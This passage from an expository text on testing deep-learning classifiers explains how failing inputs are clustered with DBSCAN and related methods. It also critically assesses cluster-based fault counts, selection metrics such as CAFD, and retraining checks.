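The clustering algorithm takes the shortened vectors and assigns each failure to a cluster or, in some algorithms, to none. DBSCAN (Density-Based Spatial Clustering of Applications with Noise) has two settings, a radius and a minimum size. It works as follows:

1. For each point, count the points that lie within the radius, including the point itself.
2. If the count reaches the minimum size, the point is a core point.
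3. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same cluster, so a cluster can extend a long way through a chain of core points.
4. A point that is not a core point but lies within the radius of one joins that cluster as a border point.
5. Every other point is a noise point and belongs to no cluster.

In a hypothetical example, a digit classifier fails on eight images, each reduced to two numbers. Four images show a 4 with a closed top, and their points A (1, 1), B (2, 1), C (1, 2) and D (2, 2) form a square. Three show a crossed 7, and their points E (5, 1), F (6, 1) and G (7, 1) lie in a row. The last shows a badly smudged digit, at H (4, 5).

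With a radius of 1.5 and a minimum size of 3, each corner of the square has all four corners within the radius, counting itself, so A, B, C and D are core points and form a cluster. F is also a core point, because it has E, G and itself within the radius. E and G each have only F and themselves within the radius, so they are border points of F's cluster. H has no neighbours within the radius, so it is a noise point. DBSCAN has put the fours and the sevens in separate clusters and left the smudge out of both.

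Other settings give other results for the same eight failures:

| Radius | Minimum size | Clusters | Noise points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | none | all eight |
| 1.5 | 3 | A B C D; E F G | H |
| 1.5 | 4 | A B C D | E F G H |
| 3.5 | 3 | A B C D E F G | H |
| 4 | 3 | all eight | none |

Raising the minimum size from 3 to 4 turns the crossed sevens into noise, so a tester who reads only the clusters would miss them. The same would happen to the ten unusual eyes if the minimum size were 11. Widening the radius to 3.5 merges the fours and the sevens, because B and E are 3 units apart, and a tester would mistake two causes for one. At a radius of 4, the smudge is close enough to D to join the cluster too.

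SAFE chooses the radius automatically. It finds the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances from smallest to largest, and looks for where they start to rise sharply. In the example, seven of the distances are 1 and the last, for H, is 3.6. The sharp rise comes after 1, so the radius is 1, which separates the fours from the sevens when the minimum size is 3. For the head-position failures, the procedure gave a radius of 0.9. SAFE then tried different minimum sizes and kept 9, which had the best silhouette score and produced 20 clusters. Real distances rarely rise as neatly as in the example, so the choice of radius is usually less clear.

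Attaoui and colleagues chose DBSCAN because its clusters can have any shape, such as a crescent or a long curve, while HUDD's method tends to find rounded ones. They regard a high share of core points as a sign of complicated shapes, and found that core points made up 90 percent of the closed-eye failures but only 22 percent of the head-position failures. But the four fours in the example are all core points even though they form a very simple shape, so a high share may mean only that the points are packed closely relative to the radius.

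### Two alternatives

DBSCAN applies one radius everywhere, so a radius small enough to separate two tight clusters may break up a loose one. HDBSCAN, a hierarchical version, considers many radii. As the radius shrinks, clusters split or lose members, and HDBSCAN keeps the clusters that last longest before they split. In the example, the group of seven breaks in two once the radius falls below 3. The fours and the sevens then each stay together down to much smaller radii, so both are good candidates to keep. The tester still has to set a minimum cluster size, so HDBSCAN can also discard a small group.

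HUDD's hierarchical clustering starts with each failure in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variation within groups. Unlike DBSCAN and HDBSCAN, it has no category for noise, so every failure ends up in a cluster. In the example, H forms its own cluster if the tester asks for three. If the tester asks for two, H joins the fours because it is slightly closer to them by this measure, which makes it harder for an engineer to see what the five images in that cluster have in common.

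The method produces a complete sequence of merges, from every failure alone to all of them together, so someone has to choose how many clusters to keep. HUDD plots the average distance within clusters, weighted by cluster size, against the number of clusters, and selects the point where adding another cluster no longer reduces the distance much. Fahmy and colleagues preferred this method to K-means, which divides the points among a number of centres fixed in advance, because they would have had to rerun K-means for every number of clusters they wanted to try.

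### Choosing the settings

Nobody knows the right grouping in real testing, so testers choose settings with scores that need only the points and their clusters. The silhouette score of a point is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the point's average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. For F, the middle seven in the example, a is 1 because E and G are both one unit away. Its average distance to the four fours is 4.56, so s = (4.56 − 1) / 4.56 = 0.78. A score near 1 means that the point lies well inside its cluster, a score near 0 that it lies between two clusters, and a negative score that it is closer to another cluster than to its own. The average over the fours and sevens is 0.73.

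That average leaves out H because noise points have no cluster. When noise is excluded, a tester can sometimes raise the silhouette score by choosing settings that discard more of the points that fit poorly, so the score means little without the number of noise points.

The score also favours round clusters. The two ends of a long, curved cluster are far apart, which makes *a* large even if the cluster has no gaps. SAFE's clustering algorithm was chosen for its ability to find irregular shapes, but the score used to pick the minimum size penalises them.

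Density-Based Clustering Validation (DBCV) suits irregular clusters better. It measures how well dense regions connect the points within each cluster and how sparse the regions between clusters are. A crescent-shaped cluster can therefore score well if its points are closely spaced along its whole length. Scores range from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues used both scores to choose the settings for UMAP and HDBSCAN, including the number of neighbours and the minimum cluster size. Across six combinations of network and image collection, the chosen groupings had silhouette scores between 0.64 and 0.75 and DBCV scores between 0.53 and 0.74. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers used them to choose the settings, and new failures grouped with the same settings might well score lower. Between 3 and 9 percent of the failures from the test sets were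 noise, and the researchers removed them before their later experiments.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues also inspected the clusters using heatmaps of the feature values, with one row per failure and one column per feature. In most clusters the rows had similar colour patterns, and the researchers concluded that the failures shared characteristics that might have caused the errors. The heatmaps are useful for spotting a badly mixed cluster, but they are poor evidence of a shared cause, because the clustering algorithm groups failures with similar feature values whatever caused the errors. A better check, which the researchers also used, is to retrain the model on part of a cluster and see whether it performs better on the rest.

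### Comparing the components

The options for each step combine into dozens of possible pipelines. Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 of them on images in the 2023 study. Zhang and colleagues extended the comparison to networks that detect malicious Android apps and networks that judge whether film reviews are positive. They first compared networks for extracting features, using UMAP and DBSCAN for the other two steps. They then kept the best network and varied the other steps one at a time.

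The best pipeline for the apps used features from DeepDrebin, a malware detector, and the best one for the reviews used features from RoBERTa, a language network. Both then applied UMAP and DBSCAN. The table shows the results when the researchers replaced one of these two steps.

| Pipeline | Apps: silhouette | Apps: DBCV | Reviews: silhouette | Reviews: DBCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP and DBSCAN | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
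| PCA instead of UMAP | 0.06 | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Random projection instead of UMAP | 0.04 | −0.46 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| HDBSCAN instead of DBSCAN | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical instead of DBSCAN | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| K-means instead of DBSCAN | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.17 | −0.28 |

On the apps, replacing UMAP with PCA reduced the silhouette score from 0.83 to 0.06. PCA did little better than random projection, which maps the data onto random directions. In the SAFE experiments, by contrast, UMAP and PCA performed about equally.

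Part of the difference may come from how the scores were computed. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they measured distances between the original feature vectors or the shortened ones. Their cluster plots appear to show shortened vectors, which suggests that the scores come from those too. If so, the scores in the first two rows of the table are not directly comparable, because UMAP and PCA produce different distances.

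UMAP pulls neighbours together, so silhouette scores measured on its output tend to be higher. Suppose it halved all the distances within the group of sevens in the example and left the distances to the fours unchanged. The silhouette score of F would rise from 0.78 to 0.89, even though the failures were the same. A fairer comparison would score both pipelines on the original vectors. For one image system, the head-position classifier, Attaoui and colleagues (2023) found similar average silhouette scores with the full vectors and with UMAP's two dimensions. This is reassuring for that system, but it is little evidence about Android apps.

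PCA's low scores are easier to interpret than UMAP's high ones. A DBCV of −0.47 means that the clusters were less dense inside than the regions between them, so DBSCAN found no useful groups after PCA, whichever measure the researchers used. PCA may be unsuitable for these apps. Each app is a list of 10,000 yes-or-no features, about 99 percent of them zero, and the features that distinguish groups of apps may be too rare to stand out. Avoiding PCA for data like these is therefore reasonable, but I am much less certain that the clusters found after UMAP are as distinct as a score of 0.83 implies.

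The four clustering algorithms are easier to compare because they all worked on UMAP's output. DBSCAN was best on both kinds of data, by a wide margin on the apps and narrowly ahead of HDBSCAN on the reviews. But DBSCAN can set aside poorly fitting points as noise, while K-means and hierarchical clustering must assign every point to a cluster. Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of clusters or noise points with the scores, so it is unclear how much of DBSCAN's lead comes from leaving points out. The app sample is also small, because the two malware detectors were each over 99 percent accurate on 21,336 apps. That leaves about 165 failures per detector, compared with more than 3,000 for each review network.

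On the reviews, the choice of feature network mattered about as much as the choice of reduction. RoBERTa's features led to a silhouette score of 0.91 and BERT's to only 0.16, even though RoBERTa is essentially BERT with better training. On the apps, the choice of features mattered much less than the reduction. DeepDrebin's features scored 0.83 and those of another detector, BasicDNN, scored 0.58. For digits and road images, Zhang and colleagues adopted a pipeline from the 2023 image study without comparing feature networks. The pipeline used features from the network ResNet-50 and scored 0.69 on digits and 0.47 on road images.

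DeepDrebin and BasicDNN were also the two malware detectors under test. For DeepDrebin's failures, the best pipeline used activations from DeepDrebin's own first hidden layer as features. This requires the same access to the model as HUDD, so the pipeline was not black-box in this case. For BasicDNN's failures, DeepDrebin was an outside network, as VGG-16 is for SAFE. The published scores are averages over both detectors, so they don't show whether features from an outside network work as well as the model's own. A tester who cannot see inside a malware detector would have to train a separate one to extract features, and might not reach 0.83 with it.

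## Counting faults by counting clusters

A researcher comparing two test methods may only need to know how many failure clusters each method reaches, without studying the clusters one by one as an engineer repairing the classifier has to. In 2021, Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore proposed treating each failure cluster as one fault, so that the number of clusters estimates the number of faults.

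The estimate assumes that failures in one cluster come from the same fault and that failures in different clusters come from different faults. *TEASMA* (2023), a method for judging whether a test set is adequate, uses the count and assumes that one input from a cluster is enough to detect that cluster's fault. To score a test set, a researcher runs the model on it, looks up the cluster of each failing input and counts the different clusters. If 100 digits produce eight failures, with five in one cluster, two in another and one noise point, the set has detected two faults.

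Detecting a fault in this sense doesn't require understanding it. A developer with one crossed 7 knows that the model fails on that image, but can't tell whether the crossbar, the slant or the thickness of the pen caused the failure. Six crossed sevens would make the crossbar easier to spot, but they would get the same score as one.

Forming the clusters also requires labels for the whole collection, so a tester with a month of unlabelled mail can't count faults this way. The count is a tool for experiments that compare test methods on labelled data.

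### The estimates

Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults this way in six combinations of network and image dataset. The datasets included Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, and SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs.

| Images | Network | Failures in training set | Failures in test set | Noise points in test set | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
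| MNIST | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 58 | 85 |
| MNIST | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 72 | 137 |
| Fashion-MNIST | LeNet-4 | 5,636 | 1,157 | 101 | 141 |
| CIFAR-10 | 12-layer network | 1,173 | 1,707 | 56 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 2,191 | 1,384 | 78 | 177 |
| SVHN | LeNet-5 | 151 | 3,009 | 213 | 147 |

A network with more failures can have fewer clusters. LeNet-5 has 9,270 failures on MNIST but only 85 clusters, or about 109 failures per cluster. The 12-layer network has 2,880 failures and 187 clusters, or about 15 per cluster. There may be fewer ways to misclassify digits than photographs. But the researchers tried more than 500 configurations of UMAP and HDBSCAN for each combination and chose the best for each, so the settings may explain part of the difference. The table is therefore poor evidence that the 12-layer network has twice as many faults as LeNet-5.

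A later count makes comparisons between models look even less reliable. In 2026, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues used the same program and settings and found 319 clusters for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, compared with 177 for ResNet20 in the table. Despite the lower number in its name, ResNet18 is a much larger network than ResNet20 and usually more accurate.

### A minimum that may be too high

Aghababaeyan and colleagues left out the noise points because, under their definition, a failure outside every cluster can't be linked to a fault. Such a failure may still have its own cause, which produced too few failures to form a cluster. They therefore describe the number of clusters as the minimum number of faults. They consider the omission acceptable because testers care most about faults that cause frequent errors.

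Leaving out noise points can make the estimate much too low. If every noise point in the SVHN test set had a separate cause, the estimate would rise from 147 to 360. For the 12-layer network, it would rise only from 187 to 243.

This argument accounts for missed faults but not for faults counted twice. The number of clusters is a minimum for the number of faults only if no fault fills more than one cluster. But the number of clusters depends on the settings, as it did for the eight failing digits. A hundred crossed sevens may form one cluster at one setting and split into upright and slanted sevens at a finer one. The estimate then rises by one although the model hasn't changed. The silhouette and DBCV scores can't prevent this, because upright and slanted sevens may well form two compact, well-separated groups.

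Splitting changes the comparison between two test sets even when a researcher uses the same clusters for both. If every failure formed its own cluster, the fault count would equal the failure count, and six crossed sevens would again count as six faults. If all failures formed a single cluster, every test set with at least one failure would have a count of one. The count is useful only between these extremes, and nobody knows which clustering setting is right.

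Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked their clusters by retraining the models, but they acknowledge that this validates the estimate only indirectly. The cluster count is better read as an estimate that may be too high or too low than as a minimum. A researcher could make it more convincing by repeating a comparison of test methods with several settings and checking whether the same method performs best each time.

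### Clusters and confused classes

A simpler way to count faults needs no clustering. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) follows Gao and colleagues in defining a fault's type as the pair of the true class and the predicted class. For example, a 7 read as a 1 and a 7 read as a 2 are different types. With ten classes, each true class has nine possible wrong answers, so there are 10 × 9 = 90 types.

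The clusters might just restate these pairs of true and predicted classes, since Aghababaeyan and colleagues include both classes among the features. LeNet-5 on MNIST has 85 clusters, which is close enough to the 90 possible pairs to suggest this. The other five combinations of model and dataset also have ten classes, but they have between 137 and 187 clusters. Even if every one of the 90 pairs were the most common pair in some cluster, at least 97 of the 12-layer network's 187 clusters would share their most common pair with another cluster. The clustering must therefore divide at least some pairs further, according to what the images look like.

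Those divisions may not reflect different causes. Cats mistaken for dogs might split into cats on sofas and cats on grass, even if the background had nothing to do with the error. The paper doesn't report what share of each cluster belongs to its most common pair of true and predicted classes. A share near 100 percent would mean that the clusters are subdivisions of class confusions, while a low share would mean that they combine different confusions.

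An advantage of counting pairs is that two researchers with the same model and images always get the same count. Aghababaeyan and colleagues fairly object that nobody has validated the pairs as faults. If the model reads both a crossed 7 and a smudged 7 as 2, the errors count as one type even though their causes may differ. A single cause can also produce several types, as the missing class in the gaze classifier did.

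The two ways of counting nonetheless give similar results for neuron coverage. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) measures what share of a collection's error types a selected set contains. Sets chosen for neuron coverage generally contained a smaller share than random ones.

### Whether varied sets reveal more faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues developed the cluster count to find out whether a varied test set detects more faults. For each combination of network and images, they drew 60 random sets of 100 images, and did the same for sets of 200, 300, 400 and 1,000. They calculated the geometric diversity of each set and counted the failure clusters it reached. They then computed the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings of the same sets. When there are no ties, it is

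ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of sets and d is the difference between a set's two ranks. Suppose the five sets ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 by diversity rank 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 by faults. Four of the differences are 1 or −1 and the last is 0, so the sum of squares is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

For geometric diversity, the correlations were mostly between 0.25 and 0.39. All 30 (six combinations at five sizes) were positive and statistically significant. Standard deviation, the other diversity measure, did so in 10 of 30 cases. The researchers also tested seven white-box coverage measures:

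| Coverage measure | What it counts | Significant positive results out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| K-multisection neuron coverage | parts of each neuron's usual range that the set reaches | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | neurons that are among the most active in their layer | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | range of surprise values, from estimated densities | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | neurons above a threshold | 2 |
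| Neuron boundary coverage | activations outside the range seen in training | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | activations above that range | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | range of surprise values, from distances | 0 |

That is 18 significant positive results out of 210, when chance alone would produce about five. The correlations for plain neuron coverage ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive; for example, the same network had correlations of −0.22 and 0.22 at different set sizes. Coverage evidently predicts the number of clusters poorly.

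Geometric diversity is a better guide, but still a weak one. A correlation of 0.3 means that differences in diversity account for only about a tenth of the variation in the ranking by faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues expect that identifying faults more accurately would raise the correlation, but it could also lower it.

The results are also more regular than expected. With 60 sets, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant. If the true correlation were about 0.3 in every case, roughly a third of the 30 results should have missed that threshold by chance, but none did.

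The smallest sets are puzzling for another reason. A random set of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about 17 failures of the 12-layer network. If the 187 clusters were equally common, those failures would fall into about 16 clusters, so the number of clusters would nearly equal the number of failures. Yet the researchers had found no significant correlation between diversity and failure rate in their preliminary experiments. If some clusters are more common than others, failures would share clusters more often, which could explain part of the discrepancy. The two counts would differ much more in sets of 1,000 images, where 171 failures would fall into only about 112 equally common clusters.

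### Diverse sets and clusters of any kind

A more varied set of images would probably reach more clusters even if the clusters had nothing to do with faults. For example, if someone grouped photographs by background colour, a more varied set would tend to contain more of the groups. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this problem with the 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 and LeNet-5 on MNIST.

They clustered the entire test set, including the images that the model classified correctly. For each random set, they compared the number of these general clusters it covered with the number of failure clusters it covered. If variety alone explained the earlier result, the two counts should have risen together, but they showed no significant positive correlation. On CIFAR-10 the correlations were 0.08, 0.17, −0.04 and −0.09 for the four set sizes from 100 to 400, and none was significant. On MNIST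 they were −0.27, 0.04, −0.002 and −0.10, and only the first, at size 100, was significant. The researchers concluded that variety was not a confounding factor.

That conclusion is too strong. The paper doesn't report how many general clusters there were. If the test set formed about ten, one for each class, nearly every set of 100 images would include images from all of them, and the check could not have detected a connection. The check also doesn't test whether the choice of features affects the result. Geometric diversity and the failure clusters are both computed from VGG-16 features, so failures that are far apart in that space tend to raise both numbers, whatever caused the failures.

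A more direct check would use correctly classified images as a control. A researcher could take the same number of these as there are failures, cluster them in the same way, and see whether geometric diversity predicts how many clusters a set covers. If it did so as well as it does for failures, the original correlation would be weak evidence that diversity predicts faults.

### Letting each measure choose the inputs

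The correlations come from random sets, but a tester would use a measure to choose a set. Zhang and colleagues chose sets with 15 selection metrics and counted both failures and failure clusters. The table shows the average of each count for seven of the metrics in the classification tests. Entropy and DeepGini both measure how evenly the model spreads its output probabilities.

| Selection measure | Failures | Clusters |
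|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 105 | 10.2 |
| Entropy | 59 | 7.1 |
| DeepGini | 59 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 16 | 2.7 |
| Geometric diversity | 16 | 2.7 |
| Standard deviation | 16 | 2.6 |
| Neuron coverage | 9 | 2.2 |

On average, the measures that find the most failures also find the most clusters. This is partly arithmetic, since a test set can't cover ten clusters with fewer than ten failures. In the steering tests, neuron coverage found the most failures and the most clusters, with 11.9 clusters compared with 7.5 for random choice.

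Geometric diversity does no better than random choice, which seriously weakens the recommendation to guide tests by it. A shortage of failures can't fully explain this result, because on a mixture of ordinary and deliberately distorted digits, sets chosen for geometric diversity contained about 63 failures and reached 11.8 clusters, while random sets contained 61 and reached 11.3. The two studies used different networks, clustering algorithms and image features for the clusters, so it is hard to say why their results differ. But a weak correlation among random sets is of little use to a tester if selecting for diversity doesn't reveal more clusters.

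Distance-based surprise, by contrast, had no significant correlation with faults in any of the 30 cases when used as a coverage measure, but ranked first as a way of choosing inputs. Surprise coverage is higher when a test set spans the whole range from familiar to surprising inputs. To choose inputs, Zhang and colleagues instead selected the most surprising ones, on which the model is most likely to fail.

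The rankings by failures and by clusters differ in individual tests. Distance-based surprise was in the best statistical group for failures in 21 of the 22 classification tests, but it was in the best group for clusters in only 12. Distribution-aware test selection (DAT) was in the best group for clusters in 7. DAT selects uncertain inputs from those that resemble the training data and chooses at random from the rest.

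The divergence is greatest on film reviews. For the four networks tested on unaltered reviews, the averages were:

| Selection measure | Failures | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 121 | 2.2 |
| DAT | 33 | 6.9 |
| Random choice | 20 | 3.4 |

Random choice found a sixth as many failures as distance-based surprise but reached more clusters. Larger sets made little difference. On one of the networks, with sets of 500 to 1,000 reviews, distance-based surprise found 610 failures on average but fewer than 3 clusters, while DAT found 193 failures and almost 17 clusters. If the clusters are faults, someone who counted only failures would choose the wrong method here.

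That condition is doubtful for the reviews. The networks have only two classes, positive and negative, so they can confuse them in only two ways. Distance-based surprise reached about two clusters. The largest clusters may simply separate positive reviews that the network classified as negative from negative reviews that it classified as positive. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the clusters contain, so this is a guess, but it would explain how 610 failures could fit into so few clusters. On the malware detectors, which also have two classes, the same measure reached between 14 and 23 clusters, so those clusters must reflect more than which class the network mistook for the other.

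Some of the published cluster counts can't be right. In one malware test, random choice averages 0.25 failures but 4.25 clusters, although each failure belongs to at most one cluster. Two film-review tests have the same cluster counts as each other for all 15 metrics, but different failure counts. The main findings still hold, because leaving out the malware test barely changes the averages and no test on the unaltered reviews is affected.

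### The fault detection rate and CAFD

Raw cluster counts are hard to compare across test sets of different sizes. For DeepGD, their method that combines geometric diversity with uncertainty, Aghababaeyan and colleagues evaluated selection methods by the fault detection rate instead. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues calculate this rate for a selected set T as

FDR(T) = |F_T| / min(b, |F|)

where |F_T| is the number of clusters that T reaches, b is the number of inputs in T and |F| is the total number of clusters. The denominator is the highest number that T could reach, since 100 images can't reveal more than 100 faults. While b is smaller than |F|, a perfect score of 1 requires every selected image to fail and no two failures to share a cluster.

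The rate can fall while the number of detected faults rises. CAFD (Concept-Aware Fault Detection), which Abbasishahkoo and colleagues introduced in 2026, scored 0.75 with 100 CIFAR-10 images, 0.57 with 300 and 0.73 with 500. With 319 clusters, these rates correspond to about 75, 171 and 233 faults. A perfect rate is hardest to reach with 300 images, because almost every image would have to reveal a new fault.

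CAFD predicts which inputs will fail. Its new ingredient is the concept failure ratio, which links failures to things that people can name, such as snow or a fence:

CFR(c) = failing training images that contain c / all training images that contain c

For example, if snow appears in 400 training images and the model fails on 60 of them, the ratio for snow is 0.15. CAFD identifies concepts with CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and phrases in the same feature space, so that a picture of snow lies close to the word "snow". It then assigns each image its ten closest concepts and their ratios. Running CLIP on every new image would be slow, so CAFD uses a linear formula to translate the tested model's internal features into CLIP's space.

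A high ratio doesn't make snow the cause of the failures. Animals in snow might also be farther from the camera. The ratio only has to help predict failures, and CAFD combines it with other clues:

- the predicted class, the output probabilities and the DeepGini score
- the logits, which are the raw class scores before the network converts them to probabilities
- the share of similar training images whose label matches the prediction, with closer images counting more

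A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, learns from the training images how to weigh these clues and then ranks new images by their estimated chance of failure. CAFD needs the labelled training set and the activations of the layer before the output, so it isn't a black-box method.

Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared CAFD with five other methods on three image collections, selecting between 1 and 12 percent of each test set. CAFD had the highest fault detection rate in all 18 comparisons. The table shows the results at 1 percent.

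| Images | Selected | CAFD | Next best | Extra faults | Published improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 7 | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 10 | 31% |
| ImageNet | 500 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 25 | 21% |

CAFD's advantage is consistent but modest. The published improvements are easy to misread because they give the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that CAFD closes. On CIFAR-10, CAFD gains 0.07 out of a possible 0.32, which is 22 percent, but it detects only about 10 percent more faults than the next best method. The paper's overall improvement of 18.3 percent corresponds to an average gain of about 0.05 in the fault detection rate.

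CAFD ranks each image separately, and nothing in its training rewards it for finding different faults. It can still score well because there are so many clusters (690 for CIFAR-100 and 5,801 for ImageNet) that a few hundred failures seldom share a cluster. At small budgets, the fault detection rate therefore depends mostly on how many of the selected images fail, the quantity the cluster count was meant to replace.

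Abbasishahkoo and colleagues also excluded two important alternatives from the comparison: DeepGD, because it is too slow on large collections, and surprise measures, because earlier studies had found them less effective. But in classification tests that Zhang and colleagues published the same year, distance-based surprise reached the most clusters on average. Like CAFD, it needs activations and training data, so comparing the two on the same clusters would be fair.

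## Testing whether a cluster corresponds to one fault

Suppose a clustering algorithm puts thirty misread sevens into one cluster with a high silhouette score. The score means that the feature network gives these images similar features. It doesn't show that one defect in the classifier causes all the errors in the cluster, or that a different defect causes the errors in the next cluster. Unless both are true, testers can't use the number of clusters as a count of faults.

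Researchers have looked for better evidence mainly by retraining the model on part of a cluster and checking which other failures disappear, or by creating failures with known causes and checking whether the clusters match those causes. Several also inspect the clusters' features by eye, which is quicker but much less informative.

### Inspecting feature heatmaps

In a feature heatmap, a cluster of failures with similar features appears as vertical stripes. *TEASMA* reports between 191 and 3,118 clusters per model and uses heatmaps to support them, printing a striped example next to a messy one.

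For the steering networks, Zhang and colleagues compared a random cluster from their best pipeline (ResNet-50, UMAP and DBSCAN) with another from a pipeline that used PCA and hierarchical clustering. Only the first had even stripes, which they interpreted as a sign of a shared root cause.

The heatmaps suggest that the first pipeline forms tighter clusters, although one cluster from each pipeline is a small sample. But they can't show that the failures in a cluster share a cause. Clustering the digits that a classifier labels correctly would also produce striped heatmaps, with no fault behind them. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used heatmaps to help choose their clustering settings, so it is unsurprising that most of the final clusters looked good.

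### The retraining test

The developers of HUDD and SAFE had already retrained models on images from all the clusters together, and accuracy improved. That makes the clusters useful, but it doesn't show that each one is a separate fault. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore retrained on one cluster at a time:

1. Choose 85 percent of the cluster's failures at random.
2. Add them to the original training set and retrain the model. Keeping the original data prevents a loss of accuracy elsewhere.
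3. Run the retrained model on the remaining 15 percent of the cluster, and on all the other clusters.
4. Repeat the procedure five times with new random choices and average the results.

If a cluster corresponds to one fault, retraining the model on most of the cluster should repair the rest of it more often than it repairs other clusters. Fixing an ordinary bug has the same effect. If a programmer corrects the calendar program after seeing it fail on 1700 and 1800, the program also gets 1900 right, but an unrelated mistake in the length of April remains. The original model was wrong on every image in these clusters, so every correct answer after retraining counts as a repair.

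Retraining is slow, so the researchers tested only two networks, both on CIFAR-10 photographs, and only the ten largest clusters of each.

| Network | Clusters tested | Repaired in the same cluster | Repaired in other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 10 of 187 | 66.6% (55 to 80%) | 27.7% (27.1 to 28.6%) |
| ResNet20 | 10 of 177 | 69.0% (56.5 to 78.4%) | 29.8% (28 to 31%) |

The ranges in brackets cover the ten clusters. For the 12-layer network, the ten published results average 64.6 percent, not 66.6, but the difference is too small to matter.

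Retraining fixed failures in the same cluster more than twice as often as it fixed failures elsewhere. Random clusters would have produced about equal rates, so the clusters do contain information about which failures can be repaired together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues conclude that failures in the same cluster tend to share a fault and that failures in different clusters tend to have different faults. The first conclusion is plausible but needs better controls, and the second needs results that they did not publish.

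### What retraining repairs by itself

Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest that other clusters improved because their faults were related to the one being repaired, and because the clustering was imperfect. But retraining can change a model's answers regardless of which images the researcher adds. Suppose a network gets each of 1,000 images right in half of its training runs. After one run, it fails on about 500 of them. If the researcher retrains it with nothing added, it will get about 250 of those 500 right, even though the retraining repaired no fault. It will also fail on about 250 of the images it got right before, but the retraining test doesn't count those failures.

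*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes such losses in a network that its developers retrained on twice as much data. The retrained network misclassified 784 of 170,603 test items that it had previously classified correctly. The data changed too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of retraining, but it shows that individual answers can get worse even when the training set grows.

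The results for other clusters also suggest a general effect. They hardly depend on which cluster the researchers used for retraining, varying by only 1.5 percentage points for the 12-layer network. A few related faults couldn't produce an average repair rate of 28 percent, because completely repairing five of the 186 other clusters and leaving the rest unchanged would give an average below 3 percent.

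Part of the effect may come from the training set. Aghababaeyan and colleagues included misclassified training images in their clusters, and these make up 41 percent of the failures for the 12-layer network and 61 percent for ResNet20. The retraining data contain the whole original training set, so the model trains on those images again. Some of them may also be in the 15 percent set aside for testing, since the researchers don't mention excluding them. The model failed to learn these images the first time, but more training might be enough for it to classify them correctly.

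An obvious control is to retrain on the original training set with no failures added. Neither Aghababaeyan and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues, who later repeated the test, describe doing this. The result could well strengthen their case. If retraining alone repaired 28 percent of the failures in every cluster, then adding one cluster's failures to the training set would have almost no effect on the other clusters and would repair about another 39 percent of its own.

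### Class confusion and similar images

Even with that control, the difference between clusters could have a simpler explanation than a shared fault. Suppose a cluster consists of cats that the network mistook for dogs. Retraining on most of them makes the network more likely to classify similar animals as cats, which should correct many of the remaining errors in the cluster but do little for ships mistaken for trucks. Most other clusters involve different pairs of classes, so the cluster would pass the test even if the algorithm had split the misclassified cats arbitrarily among several clusters. This explanation is plausible here because the features include the true and predicted classes.

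A second control would separate the two explanations. The researcher would run the same test on a random group of cats mistaken for dogs, drawn from several clusters and as large as the real cluster. If retraining also repaired two-thirds of the held-out cats in this group, the clusters would be no more informative than the pairs of classes. If it repaired far fewer, the clusters would reflect something more specific. Neither study describes such a control.

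Similarity also matters within a pair of classes. Training a network on one photograph usually improves its performance on others that closely resemble it, so any group of near-copies should pass the test. Passing may be enough to tell an engineer which failures to repair together, but whether it shows that they share a cause depends on how one defines a cause.

The failures that remain after retraining are also hard to interpret. The network still got about a third of the held-out images in each cluster wrong, either because the cluster contained a second fault or because it contained one fault and too few examples for the network to learn from.

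### Split faults and small clusters

To show that different clusters have different faults, a researcher needs to compare clusters in pairs, because an average over all clusters can hide two that share a fault. Suppose one fault of the 12-layer network causes the failures in two clusters. Retraining on the first should then repair about 67 percent of the second. If the repair rate in the other 185 clusters is 27.5 percent, the average over all 186 is 27.7 percent, and a difference of 0.2 points is too small to notice.

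The published results contain only these averages. The same experiments could produce a far more useful table showing, for each cluster used for retraining, the repair rate in every other cluster. If retraining on cluster A repaired B almost as well as it repaired the rest of A, and the reverse was also true, a tester would have good reason to merge the two clusters.

Testing only the ten largest clusters makes split faults still harder to find. When an algorithm splits one fault across several clusters, those clusters are smaller and so more likely to go untested. The choice was still practical, because the average cluster of the 12-layer network has about 15 failures, and 15 percent of 15 is only about two images.

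Later studies rely heavily on this evidence, which comes from only 20 clusters in two networks. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, for example, cite it to support treating each cluster as a distinct root cause.

### Repeating the test on other kinds of data

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran the test on one model for each of four kinds of data. For each model, they picked three clusters at random instead of taking the largest, which gives a fairer sample.

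| Data | Repaired in the same cluster | Average | Average in other clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
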